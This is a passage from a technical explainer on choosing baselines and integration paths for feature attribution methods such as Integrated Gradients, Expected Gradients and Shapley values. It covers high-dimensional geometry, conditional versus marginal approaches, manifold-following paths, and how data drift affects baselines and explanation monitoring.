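Real photographs depart from this model because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Let λ₁, …, λ_d be the variances of the data along uncorrelated directions. The effective number of dimensions is d_eff = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², and for normally distributed data the standard deviation of the distance from the mean is about 1/√(2d_eff) of the typical distance. That is 0.18% in the independent model but 10% if d_eff is 50. The midpoint is then about three standard deviations inside the shell instead of 160, while the mean is still about ten standard deviations inside. Photographs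 aren't normally distributed either. For instance, their contrast varies, so a faded photograph can be realistic, but the average of a large collection is a blur that resembles none of them.

Unrealistic inputs on the path matter because the network's responses to them affect the attributions. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, isolated this effect in a function of two features. They kept the input being explained fixed and moved a small bump in the function around a circle. The attributions changed substantially whenever the bump crossed the straight-line path, even though the bump was always far from the input. They call the resulting marks "shadows". In an image classifier, an odd response to faint or double-exposed images could have the same effect.

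### Being between training examples doesn't make an input realistic

One way to define the region where a network has data is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training examples. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball. As the number of dimensions d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d training points. For d = 150,528, that number has about 22,650 digits, while ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs, has about a million training images.

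The theorem's conclusion also held in experiments with real images. Balestriero and colleagues used a trained network to turn each ImageNet photograph into 512 numbers, then kept only some of them. With 10 numbers, 90% of the test images fell inside the training images' hull. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30.

Correlations between pixels help less here than one might expect. Balestriero and colleagues found that whether new points fall inside the data's hull depends on the smallest flat subspace containing the data. Even if the data lie on a single curve, new points usually fall outside the hull when that curve bends through many dimensions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) attributes such results to volume concentrating near the boundary of high-dimensional shapes. The outermost 1% of a ball's radius contains 3% of its volume in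 three dimensions but practically all of it in 150,528 dimensions.

Networks classify many of these new photographs correctly, so lying outside the hull doesn't make an input unsuitable. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that the test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, aren't very far outside. A double exposure of two training photographs is unrealistic, yet it lies inside the hull by definition. Checking whether a baseline or path lies inside the hull therefore doesn't show whether it is realistic.

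### The nearest example is hardly nearer than the rest

A baseline close to the input would shorten the path and perhaps keep it among realistic inputs, but in the independent model even the nearest training example is almost as far away as the average one. Two samples are about √(2d) = 549 apart, with a standard deviation of 1. Among a million training examples, the nearest to a given input is typically about 545 away and the farthest about 553. With only two features, the nearest of a million samples is typically about a thousandth of the average distance away.

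The nearest photograph may also differ in content. Shifting a finely textured photograph sideways by a few pixels misaligns its values with the original's. If the two versions are then uncorrelated, the squared distance between them is twice the squared distance from the original to a plain image of its average colour. Someone searching by pixel distance would therefore choose the plain image over the shifted photograph.

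### Accidental matches and chance rankings

A random-noise baseline doesn't require finding a neighbour, but some of its values will be close to the input's by chance. Suppose each colour value in the baseline is equally likely to be any of 256 levels. If an input value is at least 5 levels from either end of the range, 11 levels are within 5 of it, so the chance of a near match is 11/256, or 4.3%. If all 150,528 values in the photograph meet this condition, about 150,528 × 11/256 = 6,468 of them will have a near match and will usually get almost no credit.

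The percentage of near matches doesn't depend on d, but the chance of having none falls as d grows. A table with 10 features has a 64% chance of having no near match, while a photograph has practically no chance of this. Averaging over several noise images helps. With four, on average fewer than one of the photograph's colour values is close to the noise in all of them, although a value that matches in one image still loses roughly a quarter of its credit.

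Averaging over random baselines adds sampling error to every attribution. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with the same standard error, the largest of d errors grows roughly as √(2 ln d) standard errors. Its exact expected value is about 1.5 standard errors for 10 features and 4.5 for 150,528 features, where the formula gives 4.9. A user who looks only at the top-ranked features is selecting for large errors, so some of those features may rank highly by chance.

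More samples reduce the problem, and it takes only about 8.5 times as many to make the largest error as small for the photograph as for an input with 10 features. But attributions also tend to be smaller when there are more features. If a logit difference of 10 is divided among 150,528 values, the average attribution is only about 0.00007. Features that the network ignores still get zero, so the features that wrongly rank highest are those with weak effects, or with effects that cancel across baselines.

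Feature rankings can be unstable even for small tables. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) computed Shapley values for a diabetes dataset with 313 training examples, with a new draw of 100 reference examples for each of five runs. The top three features were the same in only 77% of comparisons between runs.

### What values should absent features take?

Features also restrict one another's values. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data in which a person's marital status is "never married" but the replacement value for their relationship is "husband". Such contradictions become more likely as the number of features grows, because each replacement value has to be compatible with more other values.

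Researchers have debated this mainly for the Shapley value, which needs the model's output when only some features are present. The marginal approach draws the absent features from the data without considering the present ones, so the two sets of features can contradict each other. The conditional approach draws the absent features only from cases that match the present ones. The two approaches are guaranteed to agree only if the features are independent. Expected Gradients is closer to the marginal approach because it draws its baselines without considering the input.

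#### Estimating the conditional distribution

The conditional approach needs a distribution for every subset of features, and d features have 2^d subsets. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) notes that high-dimensional data don't provide these distributions directly. Suppose a user fixes some of a photograph's colour values and searches a million images for matches. If the values were independent and uniform over 256 levels, about 15 images would match on two values, and usually none would match on three.

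Sundararajan and Najmi show that if each of the input's values occurs nowhere else in the data, every feature gets the same attribution, whatever the model does. As soon as any one feature is present, the only matching example is the input itself, so the expected output jumps from the average to F(x). The first feature added gets the whole difference, and averaging over all orders splits this difference equally among the features. Accepting approximate matches avoids this, but on a diabetes dataset with 10 features, the attributions depended on how loosely they defined a match.

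The usual solution is to train a second model to supply the missing values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large pretrained models for tables to do this. But the second model's errors enter the explanation. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) found faults in two earlier methods. One reproduces the matches in the data, so it has the same problem as using those matches directly. The other can generate samples that change the values of the features that are present. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), two widely used packages for conditional Shapley importance give no confidence intervals with established guarantees, so users can't easily tell how large the errors are.

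#### True to the model or true to the data?

Some researchers think the conditional approach would be wrong even with perfect estimates. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores x₂. In the data, the two features are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with probability ½. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5. The conditional approach gives each feature 0.25, because knowing x₂ reveals x₁. The marginal approach and Expected Gradients both give 0.5 to x₁ and 0 to x₂.

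Janzing and colleagues argue that an explanation should describe what causes the model's output. The causes are the numbers a user enters, and a user can change one without changing the others, even if they always vary together in the world. On this view, it is legitimate to test the model on an impossible combination of inputs. Critics reply that the training data didn't constrain the model's output for such combinations, so the explanation may depend on behaviour that never occurs in use.

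Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice depends on the application. Their first example is a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. They ranked each applicant's features by each kind of Shapley value, then set up to 10 features to their average values in that order. Following the marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk much more. But the model was linear in the log odds, where a feature's marginal attribution is exactly the change caused by setting that feature to its mean, so this test was bound to favour the marginal ranking.

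The conditional approach did better in their second example. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. They then trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep only one gene from each correlated group. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it also credited genes that the lasso had dropped. This result also depends on the model, since the marginal approach recovered more genes with an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, than with the lasso.

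The examples support their conclusion that someone applying to a bank should get an explanation of the bank's model, while a biologist may care more about which genes carry information. Crediting unused features can also help an auditor. If a developer removes a sensitive feature but the model reconstructs it from others, conditional attributions can reveal this, whereas marginal attributions always give the removed feature zero.

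In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), the version that analysts found clearest draws every absent feature independently, although this makes impossible combinations more common. Clarity is a practical advantage, but it doesn't show that an explanation is accurate.

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) accounts for dependencies between features in Integrated Gradients without estimating a full conditional distribution. The user provides a graph of which features cause which, and a small model learns how each feature depends on its causes. If the network relies on a gene's activity, the method gives part of the credit to the protein that regulates the gene, even if the network never uses that protein directly. On synthetic data, the method matched the accuracy of causal Shapley values and cut the computing time from hours to minutes. It suits biologists who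 know much of the causal graph, but nobody has such a graph for the pixels of a photograph.

### Baselines from the input's neighbourhood

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, look for nearby baselines in the space of outputs instead of pixels. Their method has four steps:

1. Run all the training images through the network and record their logits.
2. Sort the images into a few clusters with similar logits, which serve as neighbourhoods.
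3. Within each neighbourhood, form smaller clusters and keep the image closest to the centre of each.
4. To explain an input, find its neighbourhood, draw baselines from the images kept there, and average over them as in Expected Gradients.

Yang and colleagues motivate this with a function equal to x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. At (1.5, 1.5), x₁ has the larger coefficient, but Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives 2.5 to x₁ and 3.5 to x₂, because most of the path lies in the first region. They call this result misleading, and it is for a user who wants to know how the model behaves near the input. But the attributions correctly divide between the two features the change in output from the baseline to the input.

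They tested the method on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and two networks. A good method scores high on the insertion test and low on the deletion test, which is a kind of ablation test. Adversarial Gradient Integration, one of the methods they compared, starts its path from an adversarial example:

| Method | Insertion, VGG-16 | Insertion, ResNet-34 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Deletion, ResNet-34 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
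| Local Path Integration | 0.487 | 0.547 | 0.175 | 0.257 |
| Adversarial Gradient Integration | 0.484 | 0.531 | 0.184 | 0.278 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.443 | 0.526 | 0.180 | 0.259 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.425 | 0.489 | 0.222 | 0.425 |
| Plain gradient | 0.418 | 0.487 | 0.204 | 0.175 |
| Random attributions | 0.227 | 0.355 | 0.227 | 0.356 |

Local Path Integration did best in three of the four columns, but its lead over Expected Gradients in the deletion tests was very small. The plain gradient, which needs no baseline, clearly did best in the deletion test on ResNet-34, where Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline did worse than random attributions.

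The method's main practical advantage is that it needs less computation. With five samples on ResNet-34, it did better on the combined insertion and deletion measure than Expected Gradients did with 20. But its neighbourhoods are large. Yang and colleagues used nine for VGG-16 and seven for ResNet-34, so each contains more than 100,000 training images on average and probably covers many of the 1,000 classes. Two photographs with similar logits can also have very different pixels, so the path between them can still pass through images that look like double exposures.

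### Paths that follow the data

A user can also keep the baseline and replace the straight line with a curve through more realistic inputs. If γ(t) is a path from the baseline at t = 0 to the input at t = 1, the attribution of feature i becomes

∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(t))/∂xᵢ × γᵢ′(t) dt

Here γᵢ′(t) is the rate at which feature i changes along the path. The chain rule gives completeness, as it does for a straight line. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* that, under certain axioms, this formula is the only way to divide the credit among the features once the path is fixed, so the only remaining choice is the path.

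#### Manifold Integrated Gradients

Many researchers assume that realistic images lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all images. In *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024) use a variational autoencoder to learn this surface. It consists of an encoder network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and a decoder network that turns such lists back into images.

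The method encodes the baseline and the input as lists of numbers, then searches for the shortest path between the two lists. It measures length by how much the decoded image changes. The decoder turns each point on the path into an image, and the method uses the formula above to add up the classifier's gradients along the path.

Zaher and colleagues tested the method on photographs of pets and flowers. They measured infidelity, the error when attributions are used to predict how the output changes as the input is disturbed, and maximum sensitivity, the largest change in the attributions when the input changes slightly. For the pets, the method's infidelity was 1.86, compared with 7.65 for ordinary Integrated Gradients, and its maximum sensitivity was 0.17, compared with 0.87. The method was also more robust when the researchers altered images to manipulate the attributions, but they had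 designed the alterations to fool ordinary Integrated Gradients.

Zaher and colleagues trained their classifiers on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original photographs. This favoured the new method, because every image on its path was the kind the classifier was trained on. The results show that a path can help when it matches the training data, but not how well the method explains a classifier trained on ordinary photographs. *FRInGe* compared the method with others on pretrained classifiers, but both ends of the path were reconstructions, so the method explained the classifier's output for an approximation of the photograph.

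The black baseline also remained a problem. The autoencoder couldn't reproduce plain black or white images, so Zaher and colleagues added some to its training data. This made black part of the learned surface, but a black image still didn't resemble a photograph of a pet.

#### Other ways to choose the path

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* lists several related methods, including one that builds its path with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes another that chooses the baseline so that the attributions align with the data surface. All of these methods depend on how well a model has learned the data.

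Zhang and colleagues train a network to turn random noise into realistic images with as little total movement as possible. They then run this process backwards from the input to find its baseline and path. In the ideal case, each path is a straight line, so the method is Integrated Gradients with a noise baseline matched to the input. They justify the method by arguing that it chooses the path by a stated principle that doesn't depend on the classifier. The intermediate images follow neither the noise distribution nor the data distribution, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that these images are realistic or that their paths are better than all others.

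Murphy and Shrestha replace the points on the path with probability distributions. For photographs, their path starts with broad, independent noise around the average colour and gradually narrows to light noise around the input. At each stage they average the network's output over random draws, which reduces the influence of any single odd response. The method ranked first or second on every measure they reported for two image networks. However, it still uses off-distribution inputs, because its early draws are pure noise.

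### Baselines and paths in genetics

In *Enhanced Integrated Gradients* (2020), Jha, Aicher and colleagues tested new baselines and new paths on a model of RNA splicing. In splicing, cells cut some segments out of a gene's RNA copy and join the rest, and they keep some segments in one tissue but skip them in another. The model predicts these differences from 1,357 features of the genetic sequence, such as segment lengths and possible binding sites for regulatory proteins. Jha and colleagues point out that a segment of length 0 has no biological meaning, so a zero baseline makes little sense here.

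They wanted to know which features distinguish segments that brain tissue treats differently from segments that every tissue keeps. They compared three main baselines:

- All zeros.
- The output of an autoencoder's decoder when its compressed list is all zeros.
- Median examples of the segments that every tissue keeps.

They combined these with the straight line and three other paths. One moves between neighbouring training examples. The other two are in the autoencoder's compressed space, where one follows a straight line and the other moves between neighbours.

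They grouped the correlated features, which left 781 groups. For each group, they then tested whether its attributions ranked higher for the brain segments than for a random set. This is how many groups passed the test:

| Baseline | Straight line | The other three paths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All zeros | 0 | 24, 85 and 488 |
| Decoded zeros | 73 | 354 to 534 |
| Median of the segments every tissue keeps | 621 | Similar to the straight line |

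The path strongly affected the result with the zero baseline but hardly affected the count with the median baseline, which suggests that a relevant baseline can matter more than a realistic path. The median baseline also matched the researchers' question, because it represented the segments they wanted to compare with. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients assigns credit for every difference between a segment and a list of zeros, and much of that difference is probably common to all segments.

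A higher count isn't necessarily better, because nobody knows which features matter. The test found nothing when Jha and colleagues compared two random groups, which is some evidence that it produces few false positives. But 621 is 80% of all groups, and a network trained on the highest-ranked groups stopped improving once it had about 70 to 100 of them.

Better evidence came from the liver, where Jha and colleagues' analysis pointed to a protein called A1CF as a regulator of splicing. Two kinds of data supported this. In another team's experiment on mice without the A1CF gene, the segments affected by the missing protein overlapped significantly with those spliced differently in the liver, and data on where the protein binds to RNA were consistent with the same role. These results confirm that the attributions led to a real regulator, but the analysis used two baselines and four paths, so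 they don't show which combination was best. *Identifying common transcriptome signatures of cancer by interpreting deep learning models* later used the same approach to explain tumour samples, with a median of normal tissue as the baseline.

*Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse, 2026) uses real people as the intermediate points on the path from the baseline to the input. At each position in the data, a person has 0, 1 or 2 copies of a genetic variant. With only 100 positions there are 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible combinations, so almost none of them occur in any study. The model also can't take 0.5 copies as an input, because it first converts each of the three values into a learned list of numbers, so the path has to run through the space of these lists.

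The method links each person in the training data to the most genetically similar others and finds the shortest chain from a healthy person to the patient. The segments between consecutive people still contain unrealistic blends, but each segment covers only part of the distance. A curved path can also give credit to a variant that is the same at both ends but changes along the way. Niwarthana and colleagues prevent this by excluding people who differ from the two ends at any position where the ends match.

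The method did better than ordinary Integrated Gradients on a model that predicts Parkinson's disease from brain scans and genes, both in tests that removed variants one by one and in tests that kept the combinations realistic. But the chain offers little improvement over a direct path if a patient's nearest neighbour in the study is no closer than the healthy baseline. If no permitted chain exists, the method uses the direct path.

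## What happens to a baseline when the data change over time?

A baseline made from real cases or averages describes the data as they were when they were collected. Patients get older, sensors wear out and customers change their habits, so an average patient from a few years ago may be unusual today. The user then has to decide whether to keep the old baseline or build a new one.

### Kinds of change

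Dataset shift is any change in the data distribution between one period or source and another. Write P(X) for the probabilities of the inputs, P(Y) for those of the outcomes, and P(Y|X) for those of the outcomes given an input. Shifts in practice often combine several of these changes:

| Kind of shift | What changes | Example | Effect on a baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covariate shift | P(X), but not P(Y\|X) | A clinic starts to see older patients | A typical input stops being typical |
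| Change in prevalence | P(Y) | A disease spreads | The old average outcome stops being neutral |
| Concept drift | P(Y\|X) | A new treatment makes a high laboratory value less dangerous | None until someone retrains the model |

Concept drift alone does not change Integrated Gradients attributions, because the formula depends only on the model, the input and the baseline. Retraining the model can change its output at the same baseline.

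Researchers don't use these terms consistently. *Counterfactual Explanations of Concept Drift* (Hinder and Hammer, 2020) applies "concept drift" to any change in the distribution over time. It distinguishes virtual drift, in which only P(X) changes, from real drift, in which P(Y|X) changes too. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (Shanbhag, Ghosh and Rubin, 2021) also uses "concept drift" for a change in any of the three distributions.

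A shift can be invisible in the feature means. Shanbhag and colleagues give an example with the model f(x, y, z) = xz + y + z:

| Old input | Old output | New input | New output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | (3, 1, 2) | 9 |
| (2, 2, 2) | 8 | (1, 2, 3) | 8 |
| (3, 3, 3) | 15 | (2, 3, 1) | 6 |

Each feature still takes the values 1, 2 and 3 once, so the mean baseline stays at (2, 2, 2). But the average output falls from 8.67 to 7.67 because the features now occur in different combinations. Someone who checks only the means would see no reason to update anything.

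### Keep the baseline or update it?

With a fixed baseline, a bank can compare its explanations from January with those from December, because the attributions for the same applicant change only if the model does. Over the years, however, the baseline comes to represent a typical applicant from the past, and the explanations increasingly describe how applicants in general have changed. If the bank updates the baseline, it compares each applicant with today's typical applicant, but it may then give the same applicant different reasons for the same score from the same model.

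Completeness means that the attributions sum to F(input) − F(baseline). Replacing an old baseline with a new one therefore lowers the sum by F(new baseline) − F(old baseline), the same amount for every input. This is why the totals in the climate experiment by Mamalakis and colleagues depended on the period used for the baseline.

Their network had the advantage of training data that covered every year from 1850 to 2100. Most deployed models are trained only on data from before their deployment, so a baseline built from more recent data may be off-distribution for them, even though it is typical of the inputs they now receive.

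A large change in the data does not always change the attributions much. The map for 2025 showed a strong El Niño–Southern Oscillation pattern, a natural variation in the temperature of the tropical Pacific. The attributions for 2022 did not highlight this pattern when that map was the baseline. Mamalakis and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the network had learned to ignore the pattern as natural variation.

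A user can also report both comparisons. For any two baselines,

F(x) − F(old) = [F(x) − F(new)] + [F(new) − F(old)]

With 1850–1880 as the old baseline and 2025 as the new one, this is 1.3 = −0.3 + 1.6. The first bracket shows how the input differs from the new baseline, and the second shows how the baseline has changed. The second bracket is the same for every input, so a bank would need to compute it only once per update.

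For each feature, the two parts add up to its attribution with the old baseline if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature. If features interact, the parts generally don't add up to that attribution, because the path from the old baseline to the input bends at the new baseline instead of running straight. Across all features, the parts still add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the old baseline.

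### A small change in each of 10,000 features

In high-dimensional data, small shifts in many features can add up to a large shift in a model's output. Suppose a model adds up 10,000 independent features, each with a variance of 1 and a coefficient of 0.01. The output has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. If the mean of every feature rises by 0.03, the mean output rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3, which is three standard deviations.

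If the user updates a mean baseline, each attribution for a given input falls by 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003. A typical attribution in this model is about 0.01, so the change in any one of them is easy to miss. But their sum falls by 10,000 × 0.0003 = 3, which is three standard deviations of the output. An input whose output was two standard deviations above the old average is now one standard deviation below the new average.

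The user has to estimate the new means. With 1,000 recent samples, the standard error of each mean is 1/√1,000, or about 0.03, so the error in each attribution is about 0.0003, which is as large as the change in the attribution itself. The errors of different features are independent and largely cancel when added, so the error in the total is only about 0.03. The user can therefore measure the total change of 3 to within about 1%, but can't tell which features it came from. Measuring each feature's change to within 10% would take about 110,000 samples.

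The direction of the changes also matters. If half of the means had risen by 0.03 and half had fallen by 0.03, the total would not have changed. The average output would then not show that the baseline was out of date, and 1,000 samples would be too few to detect the shifts in individual features.

### How much recent data to use

Collecting more samples takes time, and the data may keep changing meanwhile. *iSAGE* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2023) describes this trade-off for explanations computed from a sliding window of recent data, where a long window contains outdated cases and a short one gives noisy results.

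In the 10,000-feature model, the best window for the total is much shorter than the best window for the individual attributions. Suppose every mean rises steadily by 0.03 per 10,000 samples. The average of the last n samples then lags behind the current mean by the drift over n/2 samples:

| Samples in the window | Random error in each attribution | Lag error in each attribution | Random error in the total | Lag error in the total |
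| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 0.00058 | 0.000005 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.00032 | 0.000015 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 6,000 | 0.00013 | 0.00009 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

The lag errors all have the same sign, so they add up across features, while the random errors mostly cancel. A window of about 300 samples gives the most accurate total attribution, and one of about 6,000 gives the most accurate individual attributions, so no single window is good for both.

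Muschalik and colleagues use a reservoir instead of a window. It holds a fixed number of past cases, and each new case replaces one chosen at random. In a reservoir of 1,000, a stored case has a 50% chance of still being there after 693 arrivals and a 37% chance after 1,000. Recent cases are therefore more common, but older ones drop out gradually instead of all at the same age.

Muschalik and colleagues' method uses the reservoir to fill in absent features while it estimates how much each feature reduces a model's error across a data stream. Expected Gradients could draw its baselines from the same kind of reservoir, although they did not study explanations of single predictions. The reservoir changes with every new data point, so a user would have to save a dated copy to reproduce an explanation later.

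Another option is to keep the baseline fixed until a test detects a change in the data. Jacob, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) describe one such test in *High-Dimensional Online Change Point Detection with Adaptive Thresholding and Interpretability*. It forms many random weighted sums of the features and measures how far the distribution of each sum moves between two neighbouring windows of data. They report at least 48% fewer false alarms on average than popular alternatives, but their threshold doesn't guarantee a particular false-alarm rate. Such a test also responds to changes in features that the model ignores, which are no reason to replace the baseline.

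### When an outcome becomes more common

A change in prevalence can reverse the sign of the sum of the attributions, even if the patient and the model stay the same. The earlier patient's predicted risk of 20% is explained relative to the average outcome. If that average rises from 1% to 30%, its logit rises from −4.60 to −0.85, and the attributions sum to −0.54 instead of +3.21. On balance, the patient's features now lower the prediction instead of raising it.

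Whether this update makes sense depends on why the average rose. Suppose a hospital moves the model from general screening to a specialist clinic, where patients have worse laboratory values. If the model's probabilities are still correct, a risk of 20% is below the clinic's average, and −0.54 describes that difference.

Suppose instead that an epidemic raises the disease's prevalence from 1% to 30%, while sick people and healthy people each look the same as before. By Bayes' rule, every patient's odds rise by the same factor, (0.30/0.70)/(0.01/0.99) = 42.4, which adds 3.75 to every logit. The patient's true risk is now 91%, so the model's estimate of 20% is too low.

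In this case only the model needs updating. Correcting it adds 3.75 to the output at both the input and the baseline, so the old baseline is neutral again and the attributions still sum to +3.21. Updating only the neutral rate gives −0.54, because it compares an outdated prediction with a current average.

### When the numbers change but the images do not

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested what happens when only the encoding of the data changes. They trained a network on the MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, so the values ran from −1 to 0, and built a second network that compensated for this shift.

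A neuron in the first layer computes w·x + b, where w is its list of weights and b is a constant called the bias. If the shift adds a vector m to every input, changing the bias to b − w·m gives the neuron the same value as before. The two networks therefore differ only in these biases and have the same outputs and gradients for corresponding images. Kindermans and colleagues argue that corresponding images should also get the same attributions, a requirement they call input invariance.

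Integrated Gradients fails this test with an all-zeros baseline. Zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second, so the two explanations compare the digit with different images. The method passes with a baseline that fills the image with the lowest pixel value in the data. That value shifts from 0 to −1 with the images, so the difference between input and baseline stays the same.

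Kindermans and colleagues then made the shift vary from pixel to pixel by adding a checkered pattern to every image, and again adjusted the network to cancel it. A baseline of one uniform colour can't match such a shift, and the pattern appeared in the attributions with both baselines. They also made a shift from a drawing of a cat, and the cat appeared in the attributions for a digit, although the network's prediction hadn't changed.

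A baseline passes the test whenever the user adds the same m to it as to the data. The feature mean shifts by m automatically for any constant shift, including the checkered pattern and the cat, because the mean of x + m is the mean of x plus m. Kindermans and colleagues note that normalising the data can also remove a particular shift but won't protect against every transformation.

The test supports moving the baseline only when someone has adjusted the model to match the data. Suppose that in the 10,000-feature example the means rose because ageing sensors read 0.03 too high, and nobody adjusted the model. Every output is then 3 too high. With an updated mean baseline, each attribution is 0.01 × [(x + 0.03) − (mean + 0.03)], so the error cancels and the attributions match those from before the fault. With the old baseline, the attributions sum to 3 more than they should, which could alert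 someone to the problem.

### Baselines that follow the weather

Weather data change with the seasons even in a stable climate. The baselines that Higgs and colleagues suggest for weather models can all follow these changes.

One option is a daily climatological mean, which averages the same calendar date over many years. If a July day reaches 24 °C, the average for that date is 20 °C and the annual average is 10 °C, then the day differs from the daily baseline by 4 °C instead of the 14 °C it would differ from an annual baseline, 10 °C of which is seasonal. The user still has to choose which years to average, and in a warming climate that choice affects the result.

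A reference forecast or another member of an ensemble of simulations can describe the same date as the input, so as a baseline it changes with the season and the climate without any averaging. But whatever it shares with the input is removed from the attribution. In the experiment by Mamalakis and colleagues, all 80 runs had the same greenhouse gases, and the network's average error on test data was only 0.068 °C. The network's outputs for two maps of 2022 from different runs would therefore typically differ by only about 0.1 °C. If one map were the baseline for the other, there would be almost no warming to divide among regions.

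Anyone who reports a baseline that changes over time also has to state the dates and the data behind it.

### Using the old data as the baseline

A user who wants to understand the data shift itself can make the old data the baseline and the new data the input. Shanbhag and colleagues call this Drift Group Integrated Gradients. It pairs m old cases with m new ones and moves each old case along a straight line to its match. It then divides the change in the model's predictions among the features, or among groups of features and cases.

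The user chooses how to measure the change in predictions. If the measure is the difference between the average predictions, the attribution of feature i is

(1/m) × Σⱼ IGᵢ(xⱼ, x′ⱼ), with j running from 1 to m

Here xⱼ is a new case and x′ⱼ is its old partner. The attributions sum to the new average prediction minus the old one.

The difficulty is deciding which old case belongs with which new one, a choice that Shanbhag and colleagues call alignment. In a linear model it makes no difference to the features' attributions, but with interactions it can. Take F = x₁x₂, with the old cases (0, 0) and (2, 2) and the new cases (1, 3) and (3, 1). The average output rises from 2 to 3, and the two possible pairings explain this rise in opposite ways:

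| Old partner of (1, 3) | Old partner of (3, 1) | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 2) | (0, 0) | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| (0, 0) | (2, 2) | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Average of both pairings | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Shanbhag and colleagues suggest sorting both samples by prediction and pairing cases of equal rank. The Wasserstein-1 distance, another measure of change, uses the same pairing and averages the absolute differences between the paired predictions. Sorting can't determine the pairs in this example because both new cases have an output of 3.

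They also mention averaging over all possible pairings, which avoids having to choose one. If the measure is the difference between average predictions, this gives the same result as running Expected Gradients on every new case, with the old data as the reference distribution, and averaging the attributions.

Hinder and Hammer instead look for cases that are common in one period and rare in others, then match each to a similar case from another period, keeping the total distance between matched cases small. They show these pairs directly to the user and don't compute attributions from them. They warn that drift is especially hard to describe when the data have many dimensions or features without a clear meaning.

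Shanbhag and colleagues demonstrated their framework on synthetic salary data with 2,000 cases a day for three days. On the second day, an error changed "Springfield" to "springfield", so the model treated everyone as living in the other town and predicted lower salaries. Their Shapley-based version correctly identified location as the cause. It still did so after they added a drift in years of experience, which hardly affects the predicted salary, whereas an alternative that trained a classifier to detect the drift identified experience instead. They tried the Integrated Gradients version only on simple functions of three variables, so the case study doesn't show how well that version works on real drift.

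In the 10,000-feature example, Drift Group Integrated Gradients would find the total change of 3 but couldn't divide it reliably among the features. With 1,000 old and 1,000 new cases, the error in each attribution is about 0.00045, compared with a true value of 0.0003. Grouping the features helps, because for a group of 100 the true change is 0.03 and the error is only 0.0045. Grouping works here because all the features changed in the same direction. If half of a group's features had risen and half had fallen, the group's total would be zero.

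### Monitoring explanations for change

Attributions can also show that a shift affects a model. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025) train a classifier to distinguish the model's attributions for new data from those for held-out data from the training period. If the classifier does no better than chance, they conclude that the shift hasn't detectably changed how the model uses its features.

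This approach doesn't flag changes in features the model doesn't use. When Mougan and colleagues shifted such a feature, the inputs changed but the attributions didn't. The approach can also detect changes that don't show up in the predictions. If a model adds two features, and one rises while the other falls by the same amount, the distribution of predictions can stay the same while the attributions change.

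In a synthetic test, they gradually strengthened the correlation between two features without changing either feature's own distribution. Their detector's score had a correlation of 0.99 with the strength of the shift. A classifier trained on the inputs reached only 0.18, but a simple distance between the old and new predictions reached 0.97. When they added people from a group missing from the training data, a standard statistical test on the inputs (0.99) did as well as their detector (0.98). Their detector's advantage over simpler monitoring therefore depends on the kind of shift.

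They also trained an income model on 2014 data from California and applied it to 2018 data from several states and Puerto Rico. The attributions for California in 2018 were closest to the original ones, while those for Puerto Rico differed most, mainly because of place of birth.

This kind of monitoring needs a fixed baseline. If the user updates a mean baseline along with the data, a uniform rise in a linear model's features doesn't change the distribution of the attributions, as in the sensor example. A bank might therefore use a fixed baseline for monitoring and a current one to explain decisions to applicants.

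Even with a fixed baseline, the method can't detect pure concept drift without new outcome data, because neither the inputs nor the model's responses change. For the same reason, it can't predict how much the model's accuracy will fall. Mougan and colleagues applied Shapley values and LIME, which fits a simple model around each prediction, to tabular data. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) leaves open whether the approach is useful for images or text.

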